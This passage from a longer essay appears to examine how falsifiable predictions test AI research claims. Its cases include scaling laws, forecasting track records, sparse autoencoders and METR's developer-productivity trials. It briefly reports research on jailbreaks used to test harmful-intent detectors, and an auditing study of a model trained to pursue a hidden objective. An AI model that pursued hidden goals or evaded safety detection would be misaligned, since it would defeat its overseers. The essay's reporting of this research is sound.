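A factor of two may still be too much, because the test was only loosely connected to the disagreement. Christiano called it mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said it had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in areas with heavy investment. He had also said he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, as happened in 2025. After the result, one reader admitted losing track of which views had produced the disagreement.

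### Forecasting a training run

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predictions about a single model. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error on a collection of its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. It used the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the error, C is the training compute, and c is the error that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI fitted a, b and c to models trained with thousands of times less compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

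OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The GPT-4 Technical Report presents the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It says the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

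These were risky predictions in Meehl's sense. But OpenAI published them together with the results and kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The method also works only for problems that every smaller model solves at least occasionally. It can't predict abilities that the smaller models lack entirely, which are the ones people most want warning of.

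An outsider's forecast shows how hard it is to predict a model's ability from its error. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions* describes the forecast, which used an advance estimate of GPT-4's error to predict a score of 79.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The previous record was 75.2%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The forecaster correctly predicted a new record but expected less than half of the actual improvement.

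In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when induction would appear during training. Induction is the ability to predict that a passage that has started to repeat itself will continue as it did before. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting values. Induction appeared abruptly in each, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. About 975 steps earlier, each model had developed a component that looks back at the previous token. Howe's rule was that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after this component did.

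Howe then fixed the rule, published it and trained new models. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in all ten models of a wider design and in nine of ten models trained on a different artificial language. Howe had set the pass mark for the wider models at seven. The interval was about a sixth as long as the range of times in the original 30 models, so the predictions could easily have been wrong.

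Howe also looked for cases where the rule would fail. In a language that made the warning component useful for another purpose, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning induction. Requiring a second warning sign, from the model's behaviour, removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) more than doubled the number of steps between the warning and the ability, so no fixed number could be right in general.

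Across 80 runs, Howe noticed that induction usually appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning did. Because Howe noticed this pattern after seeing the results, Howe made a new prediction that the ratio would be between 1.11 and 1.36 in five new models. All five ratios fell within that interval. This test was easier to pass than the first two, since for a warning at step 5,000 the interval is 1,250 steps long instead of 300. But the five ratios ranged only from 1.16 to 1.23, so a much narrower interval would also have passed.

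Howe doesn't claim the method works on the largest models. They are far bigger, their developers train each one only once, and for most worrying abilities nobody knows what the warning component would be. Howe also keeps the dated records in a personal public repository rather than an outside registry.

### Ten hypotheses, six falsified

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI models talk to people who want emotional support. The researchers registered ten hypotheses before scoring the relevant data. Six were false, two were right, one was partly right, and they postponed one.

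One of the false hypotheses was that the ability to hold back advice would improve sharply between certain mid-sized models and the next size up. The team required a difference of at least 0.5 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that the larger model always scores higher. In the four model families tested, the differences were between 0.05 and 0.40. Another false hypothesis was that matching the user's emotional tone would improve gradually with size, but it jumped in all four families. Without registered predictions, the team could have published the jump as a discovery about emotional tone and never mentioned advice.

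The six failures amount to fewer than six independent mistakes, because one hypothesis combined two of the others and failed automatically when they did. Huang and colleagues argue that a procedure with six failures is more credible than one with ten successes, and that a calibrated procedure should produce six failures in ten. They are right that reporting the failures makes the rest of the paper easier to trust. But six failures in ten show good calibration only if the team expected about that many, and the team says the verdicts were the opposite of what it had expected. The failures are mainly evidence against the team's ideas about how such behaviour develops.

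The paper's most striking result is a 2.44-point drop, on a ten-point scale, in the score for holding back advice between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Because this was the largest of 198 changes, the team calculated how often chance alone would produce a maximum that large, which was 0.26% of the time. That is a sensible check when nobody predicted which change would stand out. The team acknowledges that it registered its hypotheses internally.

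### Scored track records

Public forecasts let readers compare forecasters as well as theses. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that METR's longest measured time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. Seven weeks later Cotra called this forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and Cotra now guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by December.

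So far the January forecast looks better than the correction, since the longest time horizon in METR's November update was 27 hours. But that update used new, harder tasks. Cotra had also expected METR to have trouble measuring the true time horizon, and wondered whether time horizons would still mean much for projects that a team can divide up. A measure can therefore stop being useful before the forecast's date.

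Todd (2026) compared predictions from several groups, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

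"Almost everyone" is too strong, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people who were mostly recruited by a newsletter about AI. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
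| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted FrontierMath results well but were too optimistic about software. They made a large error on revenue, partly because the survey gave them a starting figure that was several months old. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of benchmark scores gave little evidence about whose timeline was right.

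The choice of forecasts also affects the verdict. Todd concludes that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions and finds that, of the five settled so far, only the olympiad gold prediction came true. The misses include claims by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. The two verdicts are compatible because only Todd gives credit for predictions that came true up to a year late. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018.

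In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts gave probabilities, so the results show more than how many predictions were right. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
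| MATH benchmark score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading) score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four outcomes aren't independent, since all of them depend on how fast language models improved. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but the combined evidence could be closer to a single ratio of 3 or 4. The olympiad result counts for more here than it did in the comparison between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's 16% was about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

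The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 settled questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Neither group did better than a simple rule that extended current trends, or one that assumed no change. Accuracy had no clear relationship with people's estimates of existential risk, so the short-term results don't show whose long-term fears are justified.

### Grading *AI 2027*

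*AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might develop and gives many figures that could turn out wrong. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while scores on a software benchmark had risen much more slowly than predicted.

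Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging over categories gives 58–66% of the predicted speed, but the median of the individual predictions is 84%. The scenario, published in April 2025, places the arrival of superintelligence at the end of 2027. If everything continued at 58% of the predicted speed, counting from publication, that date would move to about the end of 2029. At 84%, it would move to the middle of 2028. They explain why they prefer the lower figures, but they made that choice after seeing the results.

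They also found a mistake in their published graph of how quickly time horizons would grow. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the original graph predicted and 104% as fast as a corrected version predicted. They reported both figures, so readers can decide how much credit to give. Forecasters should normally be judged on what they published, but the corrected graph is a better test of the underlying model.

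Their grading still shows the value of writing down figures. They could estimate that progress was at 65% of the predicted pace only because the scenario included numbers. This record also makes their more recent forecasts, from November 2026, easier to evaluate.

### Changing one's mind without a criterion

De Neufville's change of mind about AI forecasters is harder to assess. In the August 2026 essay announcing it, de Neufville cites the models' success with open mathematical problems and their places near the top of a forecasting contest. These are good reasons, but de Neufville doesn't connect them to a score or ranking chosen in advance at which to concede.

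Suppose de Neufville had written in 2025, "I'll change my mind if an AI finishes in the top three of a Metaculus Cup." The company de Neufville works with came third in the spring 2026 cup, so readers would have known when to expect a change of mind and could have fairly objected if there wasn't one.

Todd had a similar difficulty with a March 2025 article, which projected current trends but didn't present the figures as formal forecasts. Looking back, Todd could say only that about three of the figures were on track and "three or four" were too slow. Assessing the formal forecasts from that August took much less judgement.

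### Does preregistration stifle exploration?

Preregistration seems best suited to studies like drug trials, where researchers have studied the treatment for years and know what to measure. AI researchers often examine a new model, and the most interesting result may be one nobody thought to ask about.

A registered plan can also commit a researcher to a poor measure. Howe planned to compare two forecasting methods by how well each predicted the order in which the models learned induction. The method based on training error tied with the warning component, but it typically gave only 50 steps' warning, so it was detecting induction almost as it appeared. Howe reported the tie as planned and then added the length of the warning as a second measure.

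Preregistration allows additions like this as long as the researcher labels them. For *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers registered two hypotheses about what happens when a user tries to talk a language model into a wrong answer. They expected the model to express more confidence afterwards, but it expressed less. They also expected a measure of the model's internal activity to be better than its stated confidence at predicting whether its final answer was correct, but the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. They reported both failures, kept investigating, and labelled nearly everything else in the paper exploratory.

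An idea that comes out of exploration needs to be tested on new data. In *Before the Choice* (2026), researchers searched a model's internal activity for information about the option it hadn't chosen and found none. Either the information wasn't there or their instrument couldn't read it. They treated this as a new question and ruled out using the same test data to choose a new method, because any method chosen that way would already fit those data.

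Scientists who had tried preregistration said it caused stress and made projects longer, although they recommended it overall, according to research cited by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams. Delays are more serious in AI than in most fields because the models may be out of date by the time the study appears. For a quick look at a new model, a full plan may not be worth the time. Researchers can instead post a dated public note with one prediction and a threshold, which takes a few minutes. Cotra's January forecasts were only a blog post.

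## Research programmes that changed course after a test

Recording a prediction achieves little unless somebody acts on the result. In three recent cases, researchers tested an idea that they or their field relied on, then changed their approach. None had published a full falsification criterion, with a threshold and a consequence, so readers have to infer what result would have led them to continue as before.

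### How to spend training compute

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so doubling one means halving the other.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how to divide the budget. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and found that error fell smoothly with size and with data, as long as nothing else was holding the model back:

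L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

Here L is the error, and N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the error by about 5%. For a fixed budget, they concluded that the best model size and amount of data grow as

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model about 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," the paper said. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind used the same amount of text for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters.

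Anyone with enough compute could have refuted this advice by training two models of different sizes with the same amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues didn't say what result would make them give up the exponent of 0.73, but they calculated where their equations must fail. On their recommended path, the data grows so slowly that it should eventually limit the model, and the error should then fall more slowly than their compute formula predicted. The formula's prediction crosses the limit set by the data at about 10,000 petaFLOP-days, give or take a factor of ten (a petaFLOP-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). They also acknowledged that they hadn't tried higher learning rates on short training runs.

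DeepMind had used about 6,700 petaFLOP-days to train Gopher, so the decisive test took place close to the scale where Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to break down. But the problem was in their small training runs, not in models running out of things to learn from text, as they had expected.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind re-examined the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent for model size in three ways.

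| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Train each size of model for four different lengths of time, and find the best size at each level of compute | 0.50 |
| Fix nine compute budgets, and find the best size for each | 0.49 |
| Fit one formula to all the final errors | 0.46 |
| Kaplan and colleagues' estimate, for comparison | 0.73 |

The formula was

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. To find the best division of a budget, substitute D = C/6N and look for the N that gives the lowest error. At that point αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which leads to

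N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are about equal, the exponent is about one half, and developers should increase model size and data at the same rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. They called the run a test of their hypothesis but left the falsification criterion implicit. Doing worse than Gopher would have counted against the hypothesis, but they didn't say how much better Chinchilla had to be.

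Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher. This was already above the 63.4% that forecasters expected the best model to score in June 2023. On BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%, and did worse on only four of 62 tasks.

The two models differed in more than size and data. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and stored its parameters more precisely, and a check on a small model showed that these changes alone improved the results. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with much less compute. They used the same settings to train a 4.7-billion-parameter model, the best size under Kaplan's law, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the best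 size under their own. The smaller model ended with the lower error.

### What the Chinchilla test could and couldn't show

One of Hoffmann's three estimates was wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original figures. They refitted the formula and got an exponent of 0.51 instead of 0.46. At Chinchilla's scale, this small difference changes the implied ratio from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had actually used.

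The original paper had also given an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed that the interval was too narrow because the fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made it stop too early. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later checked the same figure by another method and found that the interval should have been more than forty times as wide. Correcting the mistake strengthened the main finding, because all three methods now agreed.

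The corrected formula also shows how much the comparison with Gopher could reveal. The table applies it to four ways of allocating roughly the amount of compute used to train Gopher.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 80 | 1.979 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.974 |
| 140 billion | 0.7 trillion | 5 | 1.978 |
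| 280 billion (Gopher) | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 2.000 |

By this formula, a model half or twice Chinchilla's size would also have beaten Gopher, and by nearly as much. The comparison therefore severely tested the claim that Gopher was far too large for its budget, but it tested the exponent of 0.50 only weakly. The evidence for that exact value comes from the smaller models. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales.

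### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan's result to the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, but Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every model, so their short runs ended before the rate had come down. This made training on less data look worse than it was.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They approximately reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then corrected one factor at a time, over more than 900 training runs. These are their results on one of two text datasets.

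| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's original | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate to suit the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, and leave the learning rate constant after the warm-up | 0.50 |

The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Kaplan's team had used the same warm-up for every model, and it was so long that small models were still warming up when they should have been finishing training. The extra data they used to complete the warm-up made them appear to need more data than they did, so the best amount of data appeared to grow slowly with compute.

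Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed Kaplan's result to the decay of the learning rate, but adjusting the decay made little difference. The last set-up reached Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent without any decay, which supported the exponent but contradicted their explanation of Kaplan's result.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed more of the discrepancy to how Kaplan's team had counted parameters. The team had left out the embeddings, which convert each token into numbers and are a negligible part of a large model but can be more than half of a very small one. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan had used, and counted their parameters as Kaplan had. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter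 but 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The two explanations overlap, since both involve parts of the model that Kaplan's team didn't count, and both papers found that learning-rate decay mattered little. The thesis that error falls predictably with scale survived, but auxiliary assumptions about counting and tuning failed. Those assumptions distorted results most in the smallest models, and a developer extrapolating from small models to GPT-3 would have had no easy way to notice that they were wrong.

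### What developers did next

Developers soon started using more data. GPT-3 had 1.7 training tokens per parameter. According to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, Meta's LLaMA-65B had 22 in early 2023, close to Chinchilla's ratio, and its Llama 3-70B had 214 a year later.

Hoffmann's law gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of training compute but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, so going far past 20 tokens per parameter doesn't contradict it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the smallest Llama 3 model at about 1,875 tokens per parameter, and explains that developers train small models far beyond the law's optimum because they are cheap to use.

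Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters one counts. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, has 484 training tokens for each parameter it uses per token, but only 15.5 for each parameter it contains. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* counts only the parameters in use and finds that recent models have a ratio about 20 times Chinchilla's. Someone who counted all the parameters could conclude that Kimi K2 was trained on slightly less data than Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

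Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the cost of use to the law. They assume that a model gets k attempts at each problem and succeeds if any of them is right. One version of their formula is

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

A smaller model can make more attempts for the same money, so the best model is much smaller than Chinchilla's ratio would give, and is trained on far more data. Researchers tested this by training new models in the range their formula gave as best, and these outperformed models trained at Chinchilla's ratio. But all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so all were smaller than the largest in Kaplan's study, and the researchers extrapolated to budgets bigger than Gopher's. They also counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, which assumes that somebody can tell which attempt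 was right.

Hoffmann's law has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but found that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was about 20 with any of the counts. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible statistical models fit Hoffmann's data better than his formula does, though they lead to similar recommendations.

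*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the method of fixing compute budgets and finding the best model size for each also gives slightly wrong answers, even on perfect data. Meta had used a version of this method to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Using Meta's published results, Czech, Xu and colleagues estimated that the error cost about $1.4 million in unnecessary compute, a modest sum for a training run of that size.

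### Sparse autoencoders and the test of usefulness

Interpretability researchers try to understand a model from its internal activity. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can rarely match a single number to a single concept, because each number helps represent many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. In its basic form, with x for the activations:

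f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Each entry of f says how strongly one pattern, called a latent, is present. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the attempt to reconstruct x. W, V, b and c are adjusted in training to make the following as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes having many latents active at once. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

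Many latents seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. In 2024 Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when researchers increased its activation, the model generated statements that it was the bridge. Results like this encouraged the thesis that sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model actually uses, so people could understand and monitor the model by reading the latents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team put a lot of work into the method, and in 2024 it released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models.

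Researchers had mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstructed a model's activations and whether their latents looked meaningful. Neither measure shows that the latents are useful. In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind published a test of usefulness, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

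The test task was detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest methods. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. Training sets the weights using requests that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

The team trained detectors on some sets of requests and tested them on different ones, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). This gave sparse autoencoders a good chance to outperform probes, because a probe might learn accidental features of its training examples, such as wording style, and fail when these changed. If one of the autoencoder's latents really represented harmful intent, a detector that used it should keep working.

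The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. Detectors built from latents did worse:

- A single latent couldn't separate harmful from harmless requests well even in the training data.
- About 20 latents together could do so, and also worked on similar new requests, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds.
- Retraining the sparse autoencoders on conversations closed about half of the gap.
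- A linear probe did worse on unfamiliar requests when it was given the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations.

The last result is the most informative. A poor choice of latents could explain the others, but this probe could use everything in the reconstruction. Its failure suggests that the sparse autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent.

The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. It said they were still a useful tool, but it no longer expected them to transform interpretability and suspected that the field was putting too much effort into them. The team hadn't published a threshold beforehand, so this criterion was implicit too. It would presumably have continued if the latents had performed best in the test.

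Other studies had similar results. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues found in *AxBench* (2025) that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared detectors on 113 datasets, under difficulties such as scarce or mislabelled examples. Detectors using the autoencoders' latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Some members of the DeepMind team worked on this study, so it isn't entirely independent.

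### Was it a fair test?

The main objection is that the task suited the baseline. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, and their supporters value them mostly for finding things nobody thought to look for. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues made this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). The DeepMind team's experience partly supports the argument, since latents had helped the team notice flaws in its datasets.

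*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an Anthropic paper also from March 2025, tested discovery more directly. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, some with help from sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed. The result shows that sparse autoencoders can contribute to an audit, but not how much, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

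The harmful-intent test barely addressed the thesis that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery. A better test would randomly assign auditors to use either sparse autoencoders or every other tool, then count how many in each group find the hidden goal within a fixed time. If the two groups did equally well, that would count against the thesis.

Supporters can also argue that better sparse autoencoders would have won. The improvement from retraining on conversations makes this plausible, but supporters can make the same argument after any failure unless they specify how good a sparse autoencoder must be for its failure to count against the method.

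DeepMind's team didn't drop the method, and in December 2025 it released a second large collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools, for its Gemma 3 models. The same month, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's broader shift away from trying to explain everything inside a model. The team now prefers to pick a practical problem, agree on a measurable task that stands in for it, and try simple methods first. The harmful-intent test had followed much the same procedure.

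Anthropic continued to use sparse autoencoders to investigate its models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By then sparse autoencoders were an established tool for exploration, but the stronger claim that their latents are the concepts a model uses had much less support than in 2024.

### METR's developer trials

METR began its trials of AI programming tools with the thesis that the tools make experienced programmers faster, which most people in the industry took for granted. For the 2025 trial, 16 developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, then compared how long the tasks took.

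METR had no criterion for giving up the thesis, but it had recorded forecasts. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). They therefore took about 57% longer than forecast. Even after finishing, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

METR later explained that it considered the developers' misjudgement a more robust finding than the slowdown, because the lower end of the slowdown's interval was close to zero and because it suspected that other ways of working or later models would give a different result. It considered the headline "Developers Overestimate Speedup", but decided that this would play down an effect it had measured. The slowdown also seemed to conflict with METR's time-horizon results, which showed AI completing tasks that took people an hour or two. The two results can both be right,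 since the time-horizon tasks are self-contained and the developers were working on large projects they knew better than the AI did.

In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
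| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so neither group's result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference. The change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance. If these are 95% intervals and the two estimates were independent, chance would produce a change that large only about 2% of the time. But six of the original developers didn't come back, and those who did may have submitted different kinds of tasks.

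METR decided it couldn't trust the data. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others refused to take part. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that an AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

### How the selection bias arises

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% overall. The developer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps. On the remaining seven tasks, AI saves only 7%.

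Random assignment can't correct for tasks that a developer withholds, because the developer does so before METR assigns them. The trial's result can still be correct for the tasks it receives, but those are no longer typical of the developer's work. The sample of developers becomes unrepresentative in the same way if those who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

A different bias affects even the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had told them not to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was.

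METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain. The selection of tasks and developers supports this, but not every problem would make the estimates too low. Some developers said they now chose tasks that suited AI, and a large time saving on those tasks could overstate how much more useful work they get done. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

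METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made the selection harder to interpret. It believes that developers were reluctant mainly because they expected more of AI, but it can't separate this effect from that of the simultaneous pay cut. The reluctance is some evidence that AI had become more useful, but it is weak evidence because the developers in the first trial were also confident that AI was helping them.

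In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the outside analyst TFD tried to estimate the size of the bias. TFD found an overall time saving of 6%, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. One would expect this pattern if developers can partly tell where AI will help, so it makes METR's explanation more plausible. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the estimate to about 20%. As TFD says, this is a rough illustration, because nobody has data on the missing tasks. TFD also chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, partly because it gave a larger difference.

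### Which new design would work?

METR announced that it was changing the study, and listed six ways to continue. Each solves part of the problem.

Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, address the developers' reluctance to work without AI. Someone who won't give up AI on half their tasks for months might do so for a week. But researchers would learn less from a short trial about how people adapt to the tools over time, and developers could still save the tasks best suited to AI for the following week.

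If METR assigned fixed tasks, developers could not withhold any. But they would no longer be working on projects they know well. That familiarity may explain much of the original slowdown, so the new study would measure a slightly different effect.

Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI removes the incentive to withhold particular tasks. METR points out that this design is less precise and would make the selection of developers worse, since half of them would have to give up AI completely. If developers' typical times differ from one another by a factor of about 1.6, matching the precision of the follow-up's result for new developers would take about 250 people.

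Questionnaires are cheap and can reach people who refuse to join a trial. But there is good reason to distrust the answers, because developers in the first trial believed they were about 20% faster when they were 19% slower. Questionnaires might still show whether the gain is growing, if people keep overestimating it by about the same amount.

Observational data covers the heaviest users of AI, whom the trials miss. METR notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, writes about 4% of the changes submitted to the code-sharing site GitHub. However, this figure measures only use, and people who use AI heavily may differ from others in many ways.

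Evaluations of AI working alone, such as METR's time horizons, avoid the problem of recruiting developers, but they can't measure how much faster a person works with AI's help.

Short trials with fixed tasks and good pay seem the best way to find out whether AI saves time, provided some of the tasks come from projects the developers know. METR could also keep its original design but forbid AI on only one task in ten, which developers who refuse to do half their work without AI might accept. This version would need about 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision, because so few would be done without AI.

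Whichever design METR uses, it could ask developers to list all their upcoming work before they decide what to submit. METR would then know how many tasks they left out and how much time they expected AI to save on those tasks.

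## Testing whether AI will speed up its own development

METR's developer trials tested whether AI makes programmers faster. A bolder thesis is that once AI automates AI research, software progress alone will accelerate explosively. "Software" here means everything about an AI system except the hardware, including its design, training method and training data. If the thesis is true, a company could make years of progress in months without buying more chips. No company has fully automated its research yet, so researchers have to test the thesis by looking for signs that should appear beforehand.

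### Nordhaus's economic tests

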